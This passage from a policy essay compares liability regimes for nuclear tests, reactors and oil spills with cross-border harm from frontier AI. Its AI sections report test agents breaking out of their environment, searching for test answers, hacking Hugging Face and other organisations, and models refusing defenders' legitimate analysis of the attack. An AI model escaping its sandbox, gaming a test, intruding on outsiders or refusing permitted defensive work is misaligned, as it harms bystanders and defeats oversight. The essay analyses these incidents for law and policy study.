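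Even with a treaty, Canada received a settlement similar to those over nuclear tests. It got a negotiated sum without an admission of liability, and the claim could not be reopened. Canada recovered a larger share of its claim than Japan did after the Bravo test, but Japan had also asked for lost profits. Japan was paid in ten months, while Canada waited more than three years.

### Pooled cover for American reactors

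The Price-Anderson Act provides a way to pay claims larger than the money set aside, the problem that ruined the Marshallese fund. Each nuclear plant carries $500 million of insurance, the most the market offers. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large US reactor contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the pool and a possible surcharge of 5 per cent, the total comes to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Some proposals for AI liability copy this arrangement.

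Most of that money would be collected only after an accident. The owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the last instalment would arrive more than six years later. This also gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

The largest test so far of liability agreed before an accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers paid about $71 million in all for evacuation, lost wages, economic losses and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. About 2,000 people who blamed the accident for their illnesses lost in court because they could not show that they had received a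 high enough dose. Their cases show that agreeing in advance who pays does not help cancer patients who cannot prove what caused their illness.

The Price-Anderson Act covers injuries outside the United States, so people abroad can claim for an accident at an American reactor on the same terms as Americans. Congress also passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) for weapons tests, but that law does not compensate people who were downwind in the Marshall Islands.

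Under American law, victims of a nuclear accident may sue a supplier or a lender, but the operator's cover pays. The international conventions bar almost all such suits. This difference may help to explain a dispute in 2026 over Japanese finance for reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026) reported that Japanese lenders feared having to pay for a meltdown. The US commerce department had assured them orally that they would not, but had not put it in writing.

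### What the nuclear conventions offer foreigners

Three overlapping treaty systems cover civil reactors: the Paris Convention of 1960 (mostly for Western Europe), the Vienna Convention of 1963, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (in force since 2015). All three make the operator liable without fault and send every claim to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Foreign victims can therefore sue a defendant that can't plead sovereign immunity, but they normally can't sue at home.

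Since 2022 the revised Paris Convention has required nuclear operators to cover at least €700 million, and public funds bring the total to €1.5 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The revision also extended the time limit for injury claims from 10 years to 30. The new limit suits cancer claims much better, though the British test veterans, who sued after more than 45 years, would have missed it too.

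The Convention on Supplementary Compensation adds an international fund of about SDR 118 million, roughly £125 million, and reserves half of it for damage outside the country where the accident happened. The convention has only 12 parties, which agreed in January 2026 to excuse every country without reactors from contributing. Benin and Montenegro, the two members affected, would together have owed only about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026).

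The British ministry hopes that adding members will reduce claims outside the treaty system and make companies that export reactors more confident. A country without reactors would gain a share of the fund, and in return its citizens would have to sue abroad. Like the Marshall Islands, it would give up rights, but before any harm had occurred and without relying on the other side for its independence.

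Some countries still promise less compensation for damage abroad than for damage at home. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists unlimited liability for Finland's power plants for damage inside Finland, but a limit of €1.2 billion for damage outside it. Contractors of the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, have $16.59 billion of cover inside the United States and $2 billion outside.

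### Chernobyl

When the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union had not joined any of the treaties on liability for nuclear accidents. It did not tell other governments about the explosion until Swedish technicians detected the fallout two days later.

Countries downwind of Chernobyl paid for their own losses. Britain restricted sheep from about 9,700 farms, a few of them until 2012, and paid farmers £1.30 for each sheep that had to be checked. West Germany paid its farmers hundreds of millions of marks. The Soviet government responded to talk of compensation by saying that other countries' precautions had been excessive. Several governments reserved the right to seek compensation, but none made a claim.

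The countries affected by the Chernobyl accident had no court to go to, since the Soviet Union had not accepted the International Court of Justice's authority over such disputes. They also had reactors of their own, and a successful claim would have set a precedent against them. Britain had a further reason to be cautious because it had tested bombs in Australia and the Pacific. Foreign donors instead ended up paying most of the roughly €2 billion cost of making the ruined reactor safe under a new steel arch.

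Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would have given Chernobyl's victims a legal claim, but most of it would have gone unpaid. In 1986 the convention let a state limit the operator's liability to $5 million at the 1963 price of gold. That was about 143,000 ounces, worth a little under $50 million when the reactor exploded, for all the victims inside and outside the Soviet Union.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted conventions on early warning and emergency assistance. They took longer to act on compensation, linking the Paris and Vienna liability systems in 1988 and agreeing to higher limits in 1997. Russia has since joined the Vienna Convention and sets no limit on its operators' liability, but as of 2014 it did not specify how much insurance they must hold.

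### The tanker *Erika*

The international rules on oil spills followed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967, when Britain had to seize a sister ship in Singapore to get the owner to settle. Shipowners are now strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. Above that limit, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay, with money from companies that import oil by sea. Unlike the Nuclear Claims Tribunal, the funds can raise a new levy on those companies after a large spill, so a run of accidents does not exhaust them.

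The *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

| | € million |
|---|---|
| Most that victims could receive, shipowner's share included | 184.8 |
| Claimed, in about 7,100 claims | 388.9 |
| Paid by the shipowner's insurer | 12.8 |
| Paid by the international fund | 116.9 |
| Total paid, on 5,939 claims | 129.7 |

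The fund could not tell at first whether the claims would exceed the limit, so in 2000 it paid each claimant half of the agreed loss. It raised the share to 80 per cent in 2001 and to the full amount in 2003. Two of the largest claimants, the French government and the oil company Total, which owned the cargo, had agreed to be paid last. Hotel owners and fishermen therefore got their money within a few years. Marshallese patients also received instalments, but no wealthier claimant had agreed to be paid after them.

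The fund pays for clean-up and lost income but not for damage to nature itself. French courts, however, convicted Total and others over the spill and awarded about €200 million, some of it for ecological harm. France's highest court upheld this in 2012 on the ground that Total had been reckless. Recklessness removes the protection that channelling gives to companies other than the shipowner.

The limit on payments mattered far more three years later, when the *Prestige* sank off Spain. Spanish courts eventually put the damage at more than €1.5 billion, but the two tiers together could pay only about €172 million. Governments had agreed after the *Erika* to raise the limits by half, but the increase took effect only in November 2003, a year too late for the Spanish victims. They created the optional third tier after the *Prestige*.

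### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its limit on liability is a hidden subsidy to nuclear power. The economist Anthony Heyes argued in *Regulation* (2002) that a reactor owner who need not insure against the worst accident benefits even if none occurs, just as Heyes would benefit if the government paid his car insurance, whether or not he crashed. He also argued that owners who will not bear the full cost of a disaster have less reason to prevent one, a problem known as moral hazard.

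The size of the subsidy is much less clear. One academic estimate was up to $33 million a year per reactor. Heyes co-wrote a correction that cut this to about a tenth, then called both figures unreliable because they depend on the assumption that insurers know the odds of a catastrophe.

Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the higher estimate, later wrote that there had been no direct subsidy and that the Act protected the public better than having no Act would, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He has a point about victims, because a company with unlimited liability can pay only what it owns before going bankrupt, while the American pool draws on the whole industry. But the Act could still be a subsidy even if it protects victims better.

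Japan did not cap the operator's liability when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. The operator had to hold cover of only ¥120 billion, well under $2 billion, and damages to the public have passed $90 billion, so the government had to finance the company. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. The American pool would have paid perhaps half the Japanese damages over several years, far more than the operator's cover in Japan. *Nuclear Compensation* (Miyazaki et al., 2021) concludes from Chernobyl and Fukushima that the limits in the international treaties may be too low, and these figures support that conclusion.

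The American system is weakest in its treatment of small reactors. A plant with six 77-megawatt units, a design that the company NuScale has proposed, would need at most $74 million of insurance and would contribute nothing to the pool. The government would subsidize the plant by paying the rest of any damage up to $560 million.

Victims depend on a legislature for compensation above any of these limits. Congress repeatedly funded RECA but never funded the Marshallese petition. A foreign victim of an American accident would have good reason to prefer a higher cap to a promise that Congress will consider further compensation.

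### The International Law Commission's principles

Satellites, reactors and tankers each have their own liability treaty. Starting in 1978, the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts general rules of international law, tried to write one for all hazardous activities. The Commission wanted it to cover cross-border harm caused without anyone breaking the law.

The members disagreed about who should pay. Julio Barbosa, who led the work from 1985, first proposed that the state should be strictly liable. Others objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries also worried after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, because they often could not know the risks of plants that foreign companies ran on their territory. Pemmaraju, who led the work after Barbosa, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that by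 the mid-1990s Barbosa wanted the operator to be strictly liable and the state to be liable only if it failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable care.

The principles that the Commission finished in 2006 follow the pattern of the reactor and tanker treaties. They call on states to ensure "prompt and adequate" compensation for victims. States should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance, encourage industry funds, and provide more money if these fall short. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones.

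The principles use the word "should" throughout. The Commission asked the General Assembly to endorse them, not to turn them into a treaty, and the Assembly only took note of them. It has returned to the subject several times since without going further. *Standards of Liability*, a study of environmental harm in international law, observes that states have built these rules one activity at a time, guided more by their own and their industries' preferences than by any consistent view of risk. A government can estimate what a tanker treaty will cost it, but not what it would pay under a rule covering every dangerous activity, including ones nobody has invented yet.

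### Why bombs were left out

The usual argument for strict liability applies especially well to weapons tests. *Standards of Liability* discusses the work of the lawyer L. F. E. Goldie, who argued in the 1960s that a state which exposes others to a danger they never accepted should pay for the damage without proof of fault, and in return may continue the activity. The people of Rongelap had not accepted the danger, and they could not prove carelessness because the Americans held the records.

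But states usually signed the treaties to protect the nuclear industry rather than out of fairness. Reactor builders in the 1950s would not go ahead without a limit on their liability, and exporters wanted the same protection abroad. Most of the compensation under the treaties comes from companies and their insurers. Weapons tests had no private operator to pay compensation and no industry asking for legal certainty. The treaties also covered accidents that might never happen, whereas by the 1960s the testing states had already contaminated several places and could expect claims.

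Military secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of a similar agreement on nuclear tests, since the space convention also covers military satellites such as Cosmos 954. The superpowers could accept this because debris might land on either of them and the likely damage was small. Fallout from tests landed mostly on people who could not expose the testing states to fallout in return.

The same powers refused a liability treaty when it could have been expensive for their armed forces. A 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships included warships. The United States and the Soviet Union objected, and it never came into force. Later treaties avoided the problem. The revised Vienna Convention excludes installations used for non-peaceful purposes, and the oil rules exclude warships.

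The United States did apply one kind of channelling to its weapons tests. In 1984, when people were suing the private contractors that had helped to run the tests, Congress made the federal government the only possible defendant, and the courts then held that the government was immune.

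## How frontier AI harms people abroad, and how far the nuclear comparison holds

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models on sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Google does much of its AI research in London. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. The United States and China are therefore the main developer states, meaning states where companies that build frontier AI are based. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them live outside both countries.

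Some people depend on these models without knowing it, because local companies build on them. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in South-East Asia that turns an open model from the American company Meta into a chatbot for medical advice. Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, counts as cross-border any AI harm whose effects, scale or causes reach beyond one state, which includes harms ranging from a false statement about one man to a war.

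Some of this harm is documented. People have used AI to attack computers, AI systems have broken into outside organisations, and a chatbot has spread a falsehood about a politician on another continent. The slow damage that AI may do to poorer countries' economies and cultures is mostly predicted. The catastrophes that some researchers fear have not happened.

### Attacks by people who use AI

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers take software that searches networks for weaknesses on its own, written for security testers, and run it on cheap open models or on commercial models through illegally resold access. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned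 that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate the whole month would have brought about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. In the terms used for cancer, the excess relative risk is 7 and the probability of causation is 7 ÷ 8, or about 88 per cent. AI is the suspected cause of many of the October breaches. If it caused the whole increase, a Japanese company hacked that month could show that AI more probably than not caused its loss, which very few Marshallese cancer patients could show about fallout.

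This is a big assumption, because one flaw in a popular product can lead to hundreds of breaches at once, and companies may have become more willing to report breaches. Even if the assumption holds, the calculation doesn't show which company made the model, and the attacker may have downloaded it for free.

The NCSC also gives reasons not to put all the blame on AI developers. It says that the attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, that the tools give them no new abilities, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Responsibility for a single attack could therefore be divided among the attacker, the tool's author, the model's maker, the reseller and a victim who left a password exposed, whereas the fallout from a nuclear test came from one government.

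Records of these attacks lag behind events by weeks instead of decades. On 3 November British officials still said they had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported the rise and dated it to September. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* also warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but this is still a forecast.

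### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI systems can also harm outsiders when nobody has told them to. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked its servers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately left some safeguards off. They broke out of the test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

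Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion with the help of their own AI monitoring. They told the police and announced it on 16 July. They had a log of more than 17,000 actions and could reconstruct what the agents had done, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that they did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that the models were its own.

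*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised this only when staff noticed signs of the escape the weekend after the victim's announcement. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. Both accounts may be true, but the public and the police heard from the victim first.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. These details come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's August technical report. In that report, the company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The commanders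 of the Bravo test made a similar mistake by not acting for hours on an off-scale reading from Rongerik.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and data that its users download. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and advised users to change theirs. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, one of them belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, an American cloud company. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services but did not name them publicly, so the company that caused the harm has the full list of those affected. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California later sued.

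The best-documented case of an AI system attacking outsiders is only partly a cross-border one, because the target, Hugging Face, has its headquarters in New York and many of its staff in Paris. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their agents' break-ins, including whether any organisations based in the EU had been hit. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the answers and preparing formal investigations. The Commission can fine an AI developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but it had to rely on the developers to identify the victims.

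Hugging Face was not the only organisation attacked. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Anthropic and Meta reported their cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it is hard to know whether they would have done so without it.

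### False statements and bad advice

An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after its chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. His claim was simpler than a typical nuclear testing claim, because he could produce the false statement and knew who had made the system, but it did not go ahead. Tran uses the case to show how many questions a small claim can raise, including which country's courts should hear it, which country's laws apply, and whether the developer is liable for what a chatbot writes.

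Tran's medical chatbot is a hypothetical case, and a harder one. If it gave wrong advice, patients could make a claim against the local firm, but it is legally unsettled whether Meta would owe them anything. Causation would also be hard to prove, because a patient whose illness got worse might have got worse even with good advice. Cancer patients face the same problem in proving that fallout caused their illness.

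Insurers have begun testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. They can do so because the victims are usually easy to identify and the loss is easy to measure. This cover is least likely to reach people in countries with weak insurance markets, where Tran expects governments or international bodies would have to step in.

### Slow harm and catastrophe

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed forecast of harm to poorer countries. The team wrote it for a Canadian think tank, but several of them work with the ILINA Program, a research group with ties to Strathmore University in Nairobi. They list six risks: a harsher economy, more damaging wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, further subordination of local cultures, and AI that acts against human interests.

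Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. The economic argument is that if AI can do that work for less, companies in rich countries will bring it home. The countries that lose the jobs would also lose export income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that build AI. People could point to contracts that foreign clients did not renew, but not to an accident or a date.

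They cite Myanmar as evidence that imported technology can do this kind of harm. Internet access there rose from less than 1 per cent of the population in 2011 to about 44 per cent by 2020, and platforms helped spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. That harm is documented, but it came from social media, not frontier AI. Their forecasts concern systems they expected within five to ten years, though the agents of 2026 already do some of what they described, such as carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

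People already report one slow harm, the strain that data centres put on the places around them. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) describes communities facing higher electricity and water costs. It also describes how technology companies successfully lobbied for EU rules that keep individual data centres' energy and water figures from the people living nearby. This harm is much milder than fallout, but in both cases measurements were kept from the people affected.

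No AI catastrophe has occurred. Tran mentions the possibility of military systems starting or escalating a conflict and of attacks on critical infrastructure, and notes that experts disagree about how likely such events are. Abungu and colleagues include human extinction among the risks, arguing that nobody has found a reliable way to make the most advanced models act on human values. Compensation would be useless after extinction, and it can help after lesser disasters only if a solvent payer and a working court or fund remain.

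### The comparison with nuclear tests

| | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Armed forces and government agencies | Companies, and people who use or misuse their models |
| Intent | States meant to explode the bombs, but there is no good evidence that they meant to make people ill | Developers mean to build and test models, not to harm outsiders; attackers do mean harm |
| Traceability | Everyone knew whose bomb it was; nobody could say which cancers it caused | The loss is often obvious; the model and its maker may be unknown |
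| Delay | Weeks for burns, decades for cancers | Days for a break-in, years for lost industries |
| Who holds the evidence | The testing state, which kept most of it secret | The developer, though a hacked organisation has its own logs |
| Benefits to those harmed | Few, such as wages for some workers at the sites | Often considerable, but not for everyone harmed |
| Consent | None, or given under pressure | Users mostly choose AI; bystanders don't |
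| Reversibility | Some land is still unusable after 70 years | Victims can rebuild computers; nobody can recall stolen data or a published model |

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI harm is how easily victims can trace it to whoever is responsible, and this changes what they would need. The Marshallese needed a rule linking their illnesses to tests that everyone knew the United States had conducted. Hugging Face needed to find out whose agents had attacked it, and learned only because OpenAI investigated and admitted the agents were its own. Someone hacked by a criminal using an open model may never find out which model it was. A presumption that AI caused the loss would not help that victim much, because it would not identify who should pay.

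The nuclear record is a better guide to who holds the evidence. In another security incident, known as RubyGems, OpenAI had been in contact with the EU's AI Office but had filed no formal report, according to a European Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. EU law requires developers to report "serious incidents" but is vague about how serious they must be. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the duty covered the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future ones.

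OpenAI published a detailed technical report six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, whereas the United States took more than thirty years to release the explosive yields of most of its Marshallese tests. OpenAI's report included evidence of its own missed warnings, and the company engaged two outside research groups to examine how the agents had behaved. Companies have trade secrets, but no official secrets law protects them, and Hugging Face already had its own log. When it published a 23-page account in July, OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points. The people of Rongelap had no instruments, so they could never apply that kind of pressure.

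Fallout also behaved in much the same way wherever it fell, whereas AI can harm people in many different ways. Tran borrows a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly, who sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. A reactor accident is fairly simple but has effects for decades, and nuclear tests presumably belong in the same category. A financial crash is complex and fast, and environmental decline is complex and slow. AI can cause harm in all these categories, so a fund designed to compensate hacked companies would not help a country that had lost its call centres to AI.

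### Whether people abroad agreed to the risk

IHRB argues that a few companies, and a few people inside them, decide on technology that affects people everywhere, "often without their knowledge or consent". It also finds that companies planning data centres consult the neighbours without letting them influence the outcome. Similarly, the US government sought the Bikinians' agreement only after it had chosen their atoll.

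One objection to the nuclear comparison is that most people who use AI do so because it helps them, whereas the people of Rongelap gained nothing from the bombs. A student in Nairobi can now use a free chatbot that no one could have bought ten years ago. Even some of those harmed want more AI. In OpenAI's announcement of the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

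Hugging Face is an AI company, so its view is not typical, and the reply works only for people who use AI. The Australian mayor did not need an account for ChatGPT to write about him, and the customers of a hacked company have no say in which models the attackers use. People also have less choice when their employer or bank has built AI into its services. It is fair to expect people who choose to use a chatbot to bear some of the risk of its mistakes, but that reasoning does not apply to bystanders.

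Frontier AI also differs from nuclear testing in that companies build it. The United States ran the tests and governed the islands as trustee, so it broke its own undertaking to the people it exposed. The US government did not order OpenAI's agents to attack anybody, so the claim against the developer's home state is much weaker and the company is the natural defendant. The company cannot plead sovereign immunity, but it could go bankrupt before compensating the victims.

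Countries without frontier developers may also have more power than the Marshallese had in 1946. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that India, Singapore, Brazil and others could influence how AI develops. They can host data centres for training models, and they have workers who rate models' answers during training and engineers who can adapt open models. Acting together, such countries have also shaped international rules on climate change and patents for medicines.

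The argument is persuasive for India, but it doesn't help Kiribati much, because such a small country has little that an AI company would depend on. In their 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues themselves stress how little bargaining power poorer countries have. The Marshallese had leverage in 2023 because of their islands' military value, so other small countries' leverage may also come from something unrelated to AI.

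### Warnings from a historian

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency at the University of Vienna, warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* against expecting much from such analogies. She notes the common objections that governments controlled dangerous nuclear technology while companies drive AI, and that no event like Hiroshima has shown the dangers of AI.

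She also thinks some of the supposed contrasts are too simple. Hiroshima alone did not persuade world leaders to control nuclear technology, and they took more than a decade to create the agency. The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of the atom was never clear, and governments had to negotiate it. AI companies are now drawing such lines themselves. When Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used a Chinese open model instead.

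Röhrlich also points out that President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal, which led to the agency, served partly to make nuclear technology acceptable and to draw attention away from the bomb. An offer by AI companies to pay for harm abroad could serve a similar purpose. The money could still help the victims, but they would have reason to check which legal claims they would waive by accepting it.

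Hiroshima also matters to compensation because the estimates of Marshallese cancers relied on data from its survivors. There is no comparable study of people exposed to AI, and no unit for measuring their exposure. A government that blamed foreign AI for the loss of its call centres could count the jobs lost, but it would have no accepted way to work out how many would have gone anyway.

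## What people harmed by foreign AI can claim today

Kenya has no company that builds frontier AI, but one of its courts has agreed to hear a case against a large American technology firm. This section therefore uses a hypothetical Kenyan bystander to work through the possible claims. She runs a small clinic in Kisumu. A Californian company whose products she has never used is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into her computer, corrupts the billing records and copies some patients' files. She loses three weeks' income and pays somebody to rebuild the records, at a total cost of $15,000.

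On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) takes this timeline from emails that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

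The clinic owner would probably learn of her case the same way, in an email from the company months later. If she mistook it for a scam and deleted it, she might never find out whom to sue.

### Suing at home

A Kenyan court would first have to decide whether it has jurisdiction (the power to hear a case) over a company with no office in the country. The nearest precedent is a case against Meta, Facebook's owner. In November 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. Three weeks earlier, Facebook users had begun posting that he had links to Tigrayan rebels. His son Abrham Meareg, another Ethiopian named Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022. They say Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts, and they want a fund of about $1.6 billion for the victims.

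Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. It relied on a centre in Nairobi where contractors were reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners filed (Gathimba 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta says the contractor stopped that work three months after the filing, so the petitioners might have lost this link to Kenya if they had filed a few months later. In November 2026, almost four years after filing, the two sides were still arguing over whether the petitioners could add evidence. The court has not decided whether Meta did anything wrong.

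The clinic owner's case has a closer connection with Kenya than Meareg's, because her computer was in Kisumu while his father died in Ethiopia. Kenyan courts can let a claimant serve papers abroad over a wrong committed in Kenya. She also never accepted the company's terms of service, so it cannot use them to move the dispute to America. However, her own government may not help her. Gathimba argues that it has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

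If she won, she would have to collect from a company whose money is in California, and no treaty obliges American courts to enforce the Kenyan judgment. Under a California statute, judges normally enforce a foreign court's final award of money, but they must refuse if that court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. A company with no office in Kenya might therefore ignore the Kenyan case and contest jurisdiction only when she tried to collect in California.

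Claims over false statements face an extra hurdle. Since 2010, American courts have been able to enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or if the claimant would have won in the United States anyway. The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT linked to a bribery scandal might therefore have struggled to enforce an Australian judgment against OpenAI in San Francisco.

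Ecuadorian villagers fared worst by this route. Texaco persuaded a New York court to send their suit over oil pollution to Ecuador. A court there ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay damages eventually set at $9.5 billion, but Chevron had few assets in the country. In 2014 an American judge found that the villagers' lawyer had won by fraud and bribery, and barred him from enforcing the judgment in the United States. The fraud makes the case unusual, but any claimant who wins at home may have to go to court again in a country where the defendant has assets.

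### Suing in California

The company can't deny that Californian courts have jurisdiction over it, but it can ask the judge to decline the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine for cases that another country's courts are better placed to hear. In 1981, in a case about an air crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. It added that less generous law abroad is rarely a reason to keep a case. In 1991 California's supreme court applied similar reasoning to Norwegian and Swedish patients who had received heart valves made in California, and left their claims to the courts of their own countries.

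The victims of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal got a poor result this way. A New York judge sent their individual suits against Union Carbide, the American parent company, to India. The Indian government, which had taken over the claims by statute, sought more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989. Like the Marshallese, the victims ended up with a lump sum that their government had negotiated.

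The clinic owner can reply that the logs and the engineers are in California, and that the decision to run the test was made there. The company would point out that the damaged computer and her accounts are in Kenya. If she lost this argument, she could sue in Kenya and ask a federal judge in San Francisco for the agent's logs. American law lets federal judges order people in their district to produce evidence for a case abroad, though the judge may refuse.

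If the Californian court kept her case, she would have to prove negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that under American law everyone owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, including bystanders with whom they have no contract. Two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, they imagined a case close to hers, in which a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment, and thought the company might well be liable.

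To show that the company was careless, she would need evidence such as ignored alerts or a failure to follow industry practice. Judges treat the second as strong evidence of negligence. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in towns. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts seldom add new activities to this category.

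Her kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle than proving fault. In 2019 California's supreme court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas storage site could not claim lost income from a careless operator unless the leak had also injured someone or damaged property. Courts have not settled whether corrupted records count as damaged property, and most of her $15,000 may depend on the answer. The sum is also too small to interest an American lawyer unless many victims sue together, which is harder when they live in different countries.

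Her prospects are much worse if the attacker was a criminal using an AI model. The law often treats a criminal's act as breaking the causal link between the maker and the harm, unless the maker could have foreseen the act. AI companies have publicly warned about this kind of misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some American courts have rejected claims against gun makers even over foreseeable shootings, and the law varies by state. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a victim of online theft may never find out that AI was involved. If the model was Chinese and anybody can download it, she would have to sue in China, which wrote its own version of *forum non conveniens* into law in 2023.

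### Immunity for companies

An AI company cannot plead the sovereign immunity that defeated most nuclear test victims' claims, but it can try other defences. Section 230, an American law of 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Rohingya refugees faced this defence after they sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, over Facebook's part in spreading hatred before the Myanmar army's massacres of 2017. Their lawyers asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no such protection, if Meta invoked Section 230. A federal judge dismissed the suit before a jury could hear evidence about what Facebook had done.

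Section 230 should be less useful to AI developers. It protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provides, but a chatbot writes its own sentences, and the law's two original sponsors have said that it does not cover chatbot output. It is even less relevant to an AI agent that breaks into a computer. Developers have also argued that a chatbot's output is free speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to accept that argument as a reason to dismiss a suit over a teenager's death. The Meta cases are therefore a better guide to jurisdiction and delay than to whether an AI company would win.

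### California against OpenAI

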